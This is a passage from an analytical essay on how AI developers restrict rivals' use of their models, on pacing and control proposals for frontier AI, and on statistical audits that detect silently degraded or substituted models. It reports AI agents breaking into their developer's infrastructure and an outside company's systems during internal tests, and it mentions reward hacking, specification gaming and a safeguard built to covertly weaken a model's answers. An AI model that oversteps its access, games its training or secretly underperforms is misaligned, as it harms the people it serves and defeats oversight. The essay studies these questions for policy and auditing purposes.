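The number of exchanges also doesn't show how much the Chinese models improved. Anthropic claims that these laboratories' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models, but it doesn't measure the effect in its post. Anthropic uses the claim to support export controls on advanced chips, which would hold back the same competitors.

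### Copying answers and asking for help

A laboratory that distils Claude wants a huge number of answers to train on, while an engineer may need only one good answer, such as a fix for a program that keeps crashing.

Developers need different methods to detect copying of a model and requests for engineering help. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst. One such request is harmless, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts suggest copying. A filter can look for that pattern largely without considering what an ordinary customer is working on. A filter for engineering help has to judge the content of individual requests, so it is more prone to false positives.

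Anthropic can reasonably object both to a laboratory that copies Claude and to a rival's engineer who uses Claude for help, but the commercial complaints also differ. The laboratory that copies Claude gets abilities that Anthropic paid to develop, at a fraction of the cost. The engineer is buying help that Anthropic sells to every other kind of software company, and the engineer's laboratory still needs its own data, chips and ideas.

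Some uses fall in between. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria, to use the grades as rewards in reinforcement learning. Its student model would then learn from Claude's judgments without necessarily imitating Claude's writing, and Claude would become part of the rival's training system.

### The case for refusing

Anthropic has commercial reasons not to equip its rivals, apart from any safety argument. Frontier models are extremely expensive to build, and a developer has less reason to pay for the next one if competitors can cheaply copy the last. Companies in most industries can also choose their customers. Lambert, one of the strongest critics of the original Fable 5 policy, wrote in Interconnects that all of Anthropic's actions were well within its rights. Brookings objects to model sellers being able to cut off competing applications, but does not want to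 ban the sellers from making their own, because they bring skills and resources that benefit customers.

Henderson and Lemley see a double standard in the no-compete clauses. Developers trained their models on billions of web pages, often without permission, and many of them argue in court that this was fair use. Yet they forbid competitors to train on those models' output. This is a strong objection to a developer that treats distillation as theft while defending its own use of other people's work. It is weaker against a refusal to help with engineering, because training on public writing doesn't oblige a company to work for its competitors.

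## Which proposals would also bind the developer that makes them?

A developer loses little by refusing to help rivals and may even benefit, so outsiders can learn little about its motive from the refusal. A rule that slows its own research is harder to keep. Several existing rules and proposals apply inside the company, but some of them don't restrict the research itself. Most have never been put into practice, so the last column of the table gives likely effects.

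| Measure | What it limits | Whom it binds | Trigger | Who checks | Who gains commercially |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company safety frameworks | Release and, at the highest level, development | The company that wrote the framework | The company's own assessment of a model | Mainly the company | Rivals with looser rules |
| Capability limits agreed by developers | How capable a model anyone may build | Every developer that agrees | A score on a shared measure | Undecided | Developers behind the leader, who can catch up |
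| White House accord | Nothing about speed; it requires controls and audits | Six companies | None | Company staff, an outside auditor and a board committee | Nobody in particular |
| Government cap on training | Large training runs, and research that would get round the cap | Everyone in the participating countries | The computing power a run uses | Inspectors and monitored data centres | Companies behind the leader |
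| Approval regulation | Training or release without a licence | Every developer under the regulator | A plan to train or release a model | A government agency | Companies that can afford the process |
| Research classification | Publication of sensitive findings | Researchers in and outside companies | An agency's decision that a finding is sensitive | The government | Companies that already keep their methods private |
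| Keeping a model internal | Outside access | Customers | The company's own judgement | The company | The company, if faster research is worth more than the lost sales |

### Thresholds in company frameworks

Frontier developers publish frameworks that name dangerous abilities, including AI self-improvement, and set out what the company will do when a model has them. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI will not deploy a model that reaches the "High" level until the company has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the "Critical" level, the framework also requires safeguards during development, even for a model OpenAI never means to release. A group of OpenAI leaders recommends the safeguards, management approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decision.

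Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a High rating for self-improvement requires more security and may delay a launch, but staff can keep using the model for research. Only a Critical rating affects the research itself. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a review of the framework's second version, notes that OpenAI had not yet specified how it would respond to a Critical rating.

The Critical level may also apply too late. One test for it is whether models improve at five times the earlier pace for several months. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* estimates that roughly three years of ordinary progress could build up before the rule applied, and seven months at the faster pace would produce nearly that much. The essay also criticizes OpenAI for not defining "several months" or what counts as an equivalent step between models. In the GPT-5.5 system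 card, self-improvement was the only tracked risk that no outside evaluator had examined.

The essay would have OpenAI stop when a model's time horizon, as METR measures it, passes two months, with an independent body making that decision. If two months means about 340 working hours, the threshold is between three and four doublings above METR's latest figure for public models, 27 hours. At 3.6 months per doubling, the stop would come around the end of 2027. A definite number is an improvement, but METR's estimates are still too imprecise to enforce one. Its June range for GPT-5.6 Sol was so wide that the model's time horizon could have been above or below two months.

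Anthropic sets a lower threshold, a doubling of the pace with AI as a plausible cause. The speed METR measured at Anthropic in the autumn could therefore cross that threshold and still be far below OpenAI's. As Anthropic approached its threshold, though, the visible results were a new risk report, an outside review and a higher estimate of the risk, rather than a broad slowdown. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* extended safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models with advanced AI R&D abilities. Such a review can delay the company's own researchers, but it does not limit how fast they may work.

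At least once, a developer has interrupted its internal work because of a threshold in its own framework. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking abilities in its unreleased model Astra. It paused internal activities that fell short of stricter security requirements and slowed Astra's development, as its framework required, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Eleven days later, OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold and that many Astra workloads were waiting for engineers to move them to safer systems. The new monitoring used roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitored.

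These burdens fell on OpenAI's own research, which makes this the best evidence that a company's framework can bind the company itself. But the trigger was hacking ability, and OpenAI's own agents had just broken into its systems, so the company had a strong reason to secure them anyway. The case is weaker evidence that a company would follow a self-improvement threshold, which would have to stop work that was going well.

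OpenAI has since suggested a rule that would not depend on such a threshold. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The ideal is a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those that aviation and nuclear engineers prepare. OpenAI describes this as an aspiration, partly because each new level of AI ability brings behaviour that nobody predicted.

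### Limits that developers agree on

A less careful rival may overtake a company that stops alone. By October, some people in the industry wanted a shared cap instead. *Does intelligence need a hard cap?* (Newton, 2026) describes the idea as a new topic of debate at The Curve, an annual conference for AI executives, officials and nonprofit leaders.

On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that developers agree on how far superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, may exceed people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, summarises the proposal's two principles: the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

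Such a limit would apply to what a developer builds, so the developer could not avoid it by keeping a model inside the company. It would not restrict how the developer uses permitted models, and staff could automate research as fast as they liked until they reached the limit.

Altman and Brockman want the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. They did not say where to set it, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a developer that broke it. Those omissions matter because the limit may already be close. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has reported that researchers can rely less and less on reading a model's written reasoning.

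The suggested metric is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Suppose a passage continues with the words "the cat slept", and the model had given those three words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, and the cube root of 64 is 4, so the model's perplexity is 4. On average, it was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. A better model might have given 1/2, 1/2 and 1/4, which multiply to 1/16, for a perplexity of about 2.5. Researchers often use the natural logarithm of perplexity instead, which is about 1.39 for the first model and 0.92 for the second.

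Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) argued for this measure a week earlier. He thinks most of a modern model's ability comes from learning to predict a huge body of text, and that later techniques mainly put that ability to use. On OpenAI's test text, GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and Pachocki expects more transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68.

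Developers may not have long to negotiate. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then. A drop from 0.76 to 0.70 would have taken 2.7 years at the old rate but takes less than five months at the new one.

Perplexity has one clear advantage over a limit on computing power because it also reflects better methods. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Tenobrus, a METR commenter, who prefers perplexity to computing power for that reason but doubts that it is exactly the right measure for pacing. Much of the recent acceleration seems to come from getting more out of the same chips.

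The test itself would be harder to share because OpenAI took the text for it from its own codebase. Rivals can't run the test unless OpenAI gives them that code, and then they could train on it. Scores on different texts aren't comparable, so a common limit would require all the companies to use the same secret test and trust someone to keep it secret.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate. But he argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game and would push developers towards more reinforcement learning.

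The last objection is serious because perplexity is measured on the base model, before post-training. A developer that reached the limit could stop improving its base model and use its chips for reinforcement learning instead. The finished model would get better at long tasks while its official score stayed the same. Pachocki acknowledges that step-by-step reasoning, which has greatly improved models' answers, does not lower their perplexity. OpenAI also lists reward hacking, in which a model finds ways to score well in training without doing what its trainers wanted, among the growing dangers of reinforcement learning. A cap on perplexity alone could therefore push developers towards the kind of training that OpenAI paused in August. A second limit on the finished model would help, but it would again depend on imprecise capability tests.

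A shared ceiling would give a commercial advantage to whichever developer was just behind the leader and could catch up while the leader waited. It could also protect all the large developers from newcomers, if only the large ones could afford to prove their safeguards. Whether OpenAI gained or lost would depend on its position when the limit took effect. Some of its restraint has already put it at a disadvantage. Pachocki concedes that competitors can see more clearly from the published scores where OpenAI stands, and Constantin reports that the company paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost". Competition law may restrict what rivals can agree to.

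### The White House accord

Five leading developers and Nvidia signed a voluntary White House accord with the president on 29 September 2026. Its controls and audits cover the capabilities and alignment of the companies' own models, but a company can comply fully and still develop its next model as fast as before.

Gan argues that the accord will not slow the race because each company still chooses what share of its computing power goes to capability research. A company that raises that share arrives sooner and improves its odds of winning the commercial prize, and a good audit result does not change those odds.

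The audits might lead companies to do more safety research, so one version of Gan's model has every laboratory raise safety research from 5 to 25 percent of its computing power. They respond by raising capability research from 50 to 75 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 54 percent. With the same amount of safety research and a common rule on research shares, the chance of catastrophe would be 4 percent. If audits instead make safety research more productive, the laboratories also speed up, and lose between a quarter and a third of the benefit.

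The size of that response is unrealistic. Using 75 percent of computing power for capability research and 25 percent for safety leaves none to serve customers. Gan's laboratories can accept this because customer revenue doesn't count towards their goals, but real companies need that revenue to pay for chips. A drop from 75 to 54 percent would also be a large benefit for a voluntary agreement to produce. Gan argues more convincingly that an audit of safety controls doesn't change the reward for arriving first. Auditors could change it if they were able to stop a training run, but the accord sets no penalties and does not require companies to publish the results.

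The signatories say it may make sense to write the four requirements into law later. That would make the audits compulsory but still let each company set its own pace. Gan prefers a common rule on the share of computing power that companies use for research. Even a mild rule would have some effect in the model. The best rule that delays arrival by no more than a year cuts research to 7.7 percent of computing power and the chance of catastrophe to 47 percent. Somebody would have to check how each company used its chips, including for work it considers secret.

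### Government limits

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for joint action by developers, together with government measures to change incentives and help with monitoring.

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes a much stronger regime, which governments could adopt if they came to see further development as an unacceptable risk. Countries would ban training runs above a set amount of computing power. They would move all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory and let other countries verify their compliance. The ban would stop a leading developer from training its next model, even one intended only for internal use.

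Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, focuses on training because finished models are far harder to control. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. The weights of the largest open models fill only about a terabyte, and a country that deleted a dangerous model could not prove to its rivals that no copy remained.

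A fixed cap gets weaker as training methods improve. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Barnett's plan would therefore also restrict research that raises general capabilities or makes it easier to spread training over scattered chips. Anthropic's classifier covers distributed training infrastructure too, but under Barnett's plan the restriction would apply to Anthropic's own engineers.

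Inspectors could enforce the research limits by keeping track of researchers and interviewing them regularly. Relatively few people can advance the frontier, so a government would find it hard to gather them for a secret programme unnoticed. Interviews would be much less useful once AI systems did the research. Inspectors would then have to look for AI R&D among the tasks running in data centres, as Anthropic's classifier does with customers' requests, but they would also check the developer's own. Barnett warns that this may be prohibitively difficult and would rather stop developers from training models that can do AI research. AI already does much of the engineering at leading companies, so governments that want to rely on interviews have little time left.

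*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines two narrower tools that the United States could use. The first, approval regulation, requires a company to show evidence of safety and get a licence before it takes a particular step. The Federal Aviation Administration approves an aircraft's design and then, separately, its production. The Food and Drug Administration follows a drug through several stages of research, and nuclear regulators require one permit to build a reactor and another to operate it.

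A regulator could require approval before a developer trains an AI model, releases its weights or sells access to it. If only release and sale needed approval, a company could still train any model and use it privately. Requiring approval for training would bind the developer directly. So would requiring a licence to run the model, like the operating licence a nuclear reactor's owner needs whether or not it sells the electricity.

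Research classification would have a government agency decide which findings were too sensitive to publish, as officials do for nuclear research under the Atomic Energy Act. Mark and Scher trace the practice to physicists around Leo Szilard, who began holding back their own papers before governments took over during the Second World War. One of the withheld papers showed that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists mismeasured graphite's properties, turned to heavy water instead and never obtained enough of it.

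That history suggests that withholding research can hold back a dangerous rival. But the people who kept the graphite result secret could still use it, and the American reactor programme did. Likewise, an AI company that already keeps its methods private would lose little from classification, while universities and developers of open-weight models would lose a great deal. Of the two tools, classification is more like the Fable 5 safeguard.

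Classification would also be harder to defend in an American court. Mark and Scher expect judges to see it as a classic prior restraint, meaning a ban on speech before it occurs. The government could justify it only by showing a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. They think approval regulation would probably survive a free-speech challenge. But Congress would first have to give an agency the authority, and ordinary rule-making may be too slow for AI.

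### Models that never leave the company

A developer can also act without a government or a shared agreement by keeping its strongest model to itself. The best-known example is Anthropic's Model 2, which the company had no plan to release as of August.

A company has good safety reasons to withhold a model. Doing so keeps criminals from misusing it and rivals from distilling it. The company can study the model's faults before millions of people depend on it, and can use it to develop better safeguards. It can still release the model later, but it can't recall weights that people have downloaded. Most of the sales it gives up would have been to customers who aren't rivals, so a company that only wanted to hinder its competitors could do that more cheaply with a classifier.

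But withholding a model denies rivals more than any other measure. An engineer flagged by the Fable 5 classifier still gets help from a slightly older Claude and can see from public tests how good the newest model is. A rival gets no help from an unreleased model and may not know how far behind it has fallen. Biologists and outside safety researchers also lose access, though nobody suspects them of building a competitor. If the company's staff use the unreleased model to build its successor, each model the company withholds can widen its lead over rivals.

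Withholding a model can also cost a company less than it seems to, because the chips that would have served customers can be used for research. In an invented example, a company could earn $500 million in profit by selling a new model for six months. If it keeps the model and the chips for research instead, its next product arrives two months sooner, and each of those months is worth $300 million. Withholding the model leaves the company $100 million better off. If the next product arrived only one month sooner, the company would lose $200 million by withholding the model, and the decision would be better evidence of caution.

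Internal use also carries risks, because models can cause harm without a customer misusing them. During internal tests, OpenAI's agents broke into parts of its research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, provides for alignment tests and close monitoring of models that only staff can use. Barnett classes a model as catastrophically dangerous if it can substantially help to build a directly harmful successor, whether or not its developer releases it.

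Withholding Model 2 would restrain Anthropic as well as its rivals if Anthropic also kept its staff from using the model for capability research. OpenAI came closer to this with Astra in August, when it gave safety and alignment work priority in the move to more secure systems and made many other projects wait.

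## Can users detect a model that is holding back?

Someone has to check that developers follow the rules that bind them, and customers can at least check the answers they get. If a developer tells users when it switches them to a weaker model, they only have to read the notice to know. Under the first Fable 5 design, users would have received no notice, so a customer who suspected silent degradation would have had to show it from the answers alone.

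### Why a weakened answer is hard to recognise

One bad answer is weak evidence that a model is holding back, because good models often fail. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents on the same 500 software problems, ten times in each of twelve configurations. One agent solved 34.4 percent of the problems in an average run. Given five attempts at each problem, it solved 52.9 percent at least once but only 15.5 percent every time. So on more than a third of the problems, the same agent with the same settings sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed.

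Total scores also varied, with the best and worst of ten identical runs differing by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the configuration. Scores still varied when the researchers set the model to always pick the most likely next word, because the hardware and software that run a model introduce small differences.

Developers also weaken their models by accident. In the spring of 2026, users complained for weeks that Claude Code had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes: a lower default for how long the model reasons, a bug that kept deleting its earlier reasoning, and an instruction to keep answers short. Anthropic could inspect its whole system, yet its tests did not reproduce the problems at first. The instruction had passed several weeks of testing before a broader set of tests revealed a 3 percent drop.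 Anthropic wrote in the same post, "We never intentionally degrade our models," but less than two months later it released Fable 5 with a safeguard designed to degrade the model.

A user can recognise a weakened answer only by comparing it with an unweakened one. Most customers could not use Mythos 5 for this, and Anthropic had built the safeguard into Fable 5 from the first day, so there were no earlier, unrestricted answers either.

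### Testing whether two models are the same

Because single answers vary so much, statistical tests compare many of them. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, designed a test for people who use a model through another company's service. The user sends the same prompts to the service and to a trusted reference copy. The test then takes pairs of answers and counts the positions at which they have the same token, meaning a word or part of a word. If two reference answers match at *a* positions on average, two answers from the service at *b*, and one of each at *c*, the distance between the models is

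*a* + *b* − 2*c*.

If both sets of answers come from the same model, *a*, *b* and *c* are about equal and the distance is close to zero. If the averages were 12, 14 and 10, for example, the distance would be 6. To check whether a distance of 6 could be due to chance, the user shuffles the answers between the two groups many times and recalculates the distance each time. If fewer than 5 percent of the shuffles give a distance of 6 or more, the difference is statistically significant.

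With about ten answers per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4 percent, meaning that it typically detected an altered model about three times in four. Gao and colleagues then applied it to 31 commercial endpoints, the addresses at which nine companies served four of Meta's open-weight Llama models. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Eleven endpoints gave different answers from the weights Meta had released. One company's version of a small Llama model differed from Meta's original about as much as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did.

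A different model is not necessarily worse, and the distance was only moderately related to the change in accuracy on coding problems. The test also needs a reference, and Anthropic does not publish Claude's weights. Users can instead compare new answers with earlier ones from the same service, but that reveals only changes made after they began collecting answers.

Later researchers found that a provider is harder to catch if it alters only some of its answers. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) simulated a provider that sent a fifth of its requests to a cheaper version of a model. Gao and colleagues' test flagged this provider about 5 percent of the time, no more often than it would flag an honest one. Anthropic expected its original safeguard to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, so an audit with ordinary prompts would almost certainly have missed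 it.

Honest providers also differ from one another, for example in how much randomness they allow. The test in *API-TAIL* (2026) accounts for these differences. It measures how surprising each answer would be if it came from the advertised model, corrects for anything that shifts the whole batch, and counts the answers that are still very surprising. When a provider replaced 10 percent of its answers, the test caught it at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of 16 settings, using 200 requests. The short-answer trials also included two older tests, one by Gao and colleagues and one from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025). Neither caught any of the main substitutes once the researchers had adjusted it to tolerate honest differences.

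*API-TAIL* performed worst when the substitute was the previous release of the same model. In one setting, it never detected a 10 percent substitution of this kind, even with 400 requests. A secret switch from a new Claude to an older one would be a similar case, and an outside auditor would not have the weights the test requires.

Cheaper methods monitor a service for changes over time. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent a one-letter prompt to 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months. They recorded the probabilities of possible next tokens and found 37 suspected changes. This works only where the provider reveals those probabilities, and Cai and colleagues listed Anthropic among those that did not. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) needed only the text. They searched for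 prompts on which a model is almost evenly divided between two next tokens, because even a tiny change to the model then alters which token it favors. Over 23 days, 8 of 53 endpoints changed. Hourly monitoring would cost about 52 cents a year per endpoint.

Either kind of monitoring could detect a developer changing a model for all users. Both would probably miss a safeguard that acts only on requests about frontier LLM development, because a one-letter prompt contains nothing for the safeguard's classifier to flag.

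### How many trials a quality test needs

To find out whether answers are worse, a user can give two models the same tasks, check the results and compare pass rates. The number of trials depends on how often the user is willing to be wrong. Researchers commonly accept a 5 percent chance of reporting a difference between identical models (the significance level) and want an 80 percent chance of catching a real one (the power). If the true pass rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, each model then needs about

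*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

trials. The 7.85 is roughly (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 corresponds to the significance level and 0.84 to the power. For a fall from 80 to 75 percent, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.3475/0.0025, or about 1,090. For a fall from 80 to 60 percent, it gives 7.85 × 0.40/0.04, or about 80.

Suppose a small laboratory does work that takes an agent a full day per task, and can afford ten agents at once.

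| True fall in pass rate | Trials per model | Day-long runs for both models | Time with ten agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% to 75% | about 1,090 | about 2,180 | 7 months |
| 80% to 70% | about 290 | about 580 | 2 months |
| 80% to 60% | about 80 | about 160 | 16 days |
| 80% to 40% | about 20 | about 40 | 4 days |

The laboratory could detect a drastic weakening in a few days. Establishing a five-point fall would take seven months, longer than the five months Anthropic took to go from Fable 5 to Fable 5.2. With only 20 trials per model, the laboratory would have about a 30 percent chance of noticing a fall from 80 to 60 percent.

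Giving both models the same tasks reduces the number of trials needed, because a hard task then lowers both scores. In experiments by Bjarnason and colleagues, the pass rate of the agent that solved 34.4 percent of the problems had a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. For 500 unrelated trials with the same pass rate, it would be 2.1 points. The number of trials needed is proportional to the square of the standard deviation, so using the same tasks would cut that number by about half for this agent. Detecting a five-point fall might then take around 550 trials per model, which is still far too many for day-long tasks.

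The laboratory also needs more trials if the safeguard affects only some of its tasks. Suppose the safeguard lowers the pass rate from 80 to 60 percent on the tasks its classifier flags. If the classifier flags only a quarter of the laboratory's tasks, the overall rate falls to 75 percent, and the laboratory again needs 1,090 trials. Faulty tasks also increase the number of trials needed. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30 percent of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used coding test, are broken. If nobody can pass those tasks, a fall from 80 to 60 percent appears as a fall from 56 to 42 percent, and the number of trials per model rises from about 80 to about 200.

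False alarms also become more likely when many people test. If twenty laboratories each run a sound test on a model that nobody has weakened, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one finds a statistically significant difference. A single alarming result posted online is therefore weak evidence until somebody else repeats it.

### Comparing restricted and unrestricted topics

A customer without an unrestricted copy of a new model can compare it with its predecessor on different topics. If the new model is better at ordinary engineering but not at restricted engineering, that suggests it is holding back on the restricted work.

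Suppose the old model passes 60 percent of both ordinary and restricted tasks, while the new one passes 80 percent of the ordinary tasks and still only 60 percent of the restricted ones. Showing that the new model improved more on ordinary tasks than on restricted ones takes about 170 trials for each of the four pass rates, or nearly 700 in total, because chance affects all four. Comparing just one rate of 80 percent with one of 60 percent takes about 160 trials in total.

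An overall score can hide such a limit. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, reports that when the testing company Vals AI counted Fable 5's visible refusals as failures, the model's overall score fell only from 75.14 to 74.92 percent. But on a set of graduate-level science questions, where Anthropic's biology filter often intervened, its score fell from 93 to 56 percent.

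The article also gives results from Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks. Fable 5 passed 22.8 percent of the tasks it completed itself. When its safeguards diverted some or all of a task to Opus 4.8, the pass rate was 17.6 percent, close to the 15.8 percent that Opus 4.8 scored on its own. One would expect this pattern from a limit, but many of the diverted tasks were in science and may have differed in difficulty from the rest. The testers also knew which tasks to separate because Claude Code had logged each switch, a record they would not have had if the degradation had been silent.

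A model can show the same pattern without being restricted if its abilities are uneven. There is far more public code for websites than for unusual chips, so a new model could improve a lot at web programming and hardly at all at chip design. The choice of tasks can also produce the pattern. If the old model already passes 95 percent of the restricted tasks, the new one has almost no room to improve, and if both fail nearly all of them, a real gain may not show in the scores.

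Uneven ability is a less likely explanation if the tester chooses comparison tasks close to the restricted ones. For example, *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*, a post on LessWrong, compared Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 at making an image-recognition model train as fast as possible on one chip. Fable 5 did best. If it did no better than Opus 4.8 on language-model training, a general lack of skill at training models would be unlikely to explain the result. Testing other companies' models would also help. If their newest releases improve just as little on the restricted topics, the cause is more likely to be the difficulty of the work than a policy at Anthropic.

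A customer could also repeat Anthropic's own test of how much a model can speed up a small language model's training. If Fable 5 achieved only Opus 4.8's 33-fold speedup instead of Mythos 5's 70-fold speedup, the customer would have good reason to be suspicious, since Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights. But the customer would need the same starting code, chips and time limit. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* warns that the environments in which agents take these tests are difficult to build and sometimes contain critical errors.

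### Finding the cause

With enough trials, outsiders can show that a model's answers differ from a reference, or that they are worse on one topic than expected, but a safeguard, a bug, shorter reasoning time or uneven training could each produce that result. A sudden drop would point to a change in the service, but Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues could not distinguish a new model from new hardware or software. When they asked four providers about suspected changes, two did not reply and two said they could not share details.

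Finding no difference doesn't settle the question either. If two models each succeed in 80 percent of 80 trials, their true success rates could still be about 12 points apart. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the test of Gao and colleagues to companies that resell access to models. It cautions that a pass does not certify a service as faithful, because the test covers only the answers it sampled. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* points out that a developer could also apply a hidden change to a few customers or even to one person. An auditor with a different account might then get good answers.

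Nobody can connect a weak answer to a safeguard without knowing whether the classifier flagged that request and what happened next. The developer holds those records, and outsiders would need privileged access to see them. Even with that access, they might not be able to tell whether the developer restricted the work for safety or to hold back a competitor.

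## How could a regulator tell a safety rule from a commercial one?

A company could write the same rule because it fears dangerous progress, because it fears its competitors, or for both reasons.

Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* (2026) argues that Anthropic's leaders really believe that only they are worried enough about superintelligence, so they can protect their lead in good faith, as a way of protecting everyone else. The essay calls it "the most beautiful coincidence in the world" that the resulting policies are also great for business. It gives the 30-day retention of Fable 5 traffic as another example. Anthropic says the retention is for safety and that it won't train on the data, but the data would be very valuable for training.

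A regulator who asks Anthropic's staff whether they are sincere might get an honest yes and still learn little about the rule. The regulator would learn more by finding out whether the company would have written the same rule, with the same exceptions, if it had nothing to gain commercially.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

The economist Bruce Yandle began reviewing proposed federal regulations in 1976. He expected companies to oppose the costly ones, but some companies feared he would get rid of them. *Bootleggers and Baptists* (Yandle, 1983) explains this using the example of American laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaigned for these laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because the laws shut down their legal competitors for a day.

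The two groups want different details. Yandle pointed out in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999) that a Baptist might support a ban on drinking on Sundays, but a bootlegger would not. Yandle's example is a 1970s American law that required every new coal-fired power station to clean its smoke with scrubbers, even if it burned clean coal. Most environmental groups celebrated. So did the producers of dirty coal, because clean coal had lost much of its advantage. Yandle lists stricter limits for newcomers and exemptions for existing companies among the clues that both groups are involved.

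Reason, a libertarian magazine, has applied the bootleggers-and-Baptists theory to Sam Altman's call for an agency to license AI systems. The Fable 5 safeguard is a harder case because Anthropic wrote the rule itself, without a legislature or a visible coalition. If the rule had both commercial and safety-minded supporters, they work for the same company and may be the same people. The R Street Institute notes that alliances between bootleggers and Baptists "need not be cynical", since people in an industry can share its critics' concerns.

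A company's stated reason for a rule is a poor guide to whether the rule serves safety or commercial interests. *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), a later review of the theory by another regulatory economist, finds that which moral arguments succeed varies greatly between administrations. A company could have several true reasons and give each audience the one that audience likes best. Anthropic emphasised safety in the system card, and its spokesperson later emphasised foreign adversaries. The details of a rule are harder to adapt to an audience than the reason given for it.

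### Seven tests

A test distinguishes the two motives if a company acting for safety would usually pass it and a company acting for profit would usually fail. A company can also fail any of these tests for innocent reasons.

**Does the rule apply to the company's own staff?** Faster AI research is dangerous whoever does it, but a company has no commercial reason to slow its own research. Exempting its staff therefore suggests a commercial motive. The exemption could still be consistent with a safety motive if the company has safeguards that its rivals lack or needs its strongest model to study the danger.

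A regulator could check whether the rule changes with measurements of the danger. A company worried about a danger has reason to measure it and to tighten or relax the rule as the results change, whereas one worried about competition would tighten the rule when rivals catch up. But good measurements may not exist yet, and a company that waits for them may act too late.

**Does its scope match the danger?** A safety rule should cover dangerous work by anyone and not restrict harmless competition. The scrubber law failed this test because it applied to clean coal too. A mismatch can also come from crude tools, since a classifier can assess a request but not the laboratory that sent it.

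**Can a rival with good safeguards qualify?** Once a rival has shown that it is careful, the safety reason for refusing it is much weaker, but the commercial reason remains. However, there is no agreed standard for what a careful AI developer must show, and a competitor should not do the inspecting because it would have to see the rival's secrets.

A regulator can check whether the company applies the rule the way it applies its other safety rules. Its rules on biology, for example, show how it handles a danger when few of the people affected are competitors. If it treats only AI research differently, the reason may be competition, but it could also be haste or technical differences between the two fields.

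A regulator could check whether the rule loses the company money overall, after counting any gains it brings. A company interested only in profit would not keep such a rule, so a net loss is good evidence of another motive. Yandle describes how the timber company Weyerhaeuser restricted logging on 320,000 acres to comply with rules protecting the northern spotted owl. Restrictions to protect the owl also closed more than five million acres of federal forest to logging, and lumber prices soared. Weyerhaeuser earned $86.6 million in one quarter, 81 percent more than a year earlier. A company can still be sincere about a rule that makes it money, though, and the owls needed the forest regardless of who profited.

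A regulator could check whether the company raised the safety concern before it expected to gain commercially from the rule. If it did, it can't have invented the concern to justify that gain. Raising the concern later is evidence of bad faith, but weaker evidence when the danger is new. That is the case here, because AI became useful for AI research at about the same time as it became valuable to rivals.

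### The tests applied to Fable 5

| Test | Evidence for a safety motive | Evidence for a commercial motive |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Anthropic reviews models before staff use them, and its chief executive supports tools to pace the whole field | Staff may use the strongest models for the work that customers may not do |
| Measured danger | Anthropic also restricted biology before Mythos 5 reached the relevant threshold | Mythos 5 was below the threshold for automated R&D, and no published measurement would end the limit |
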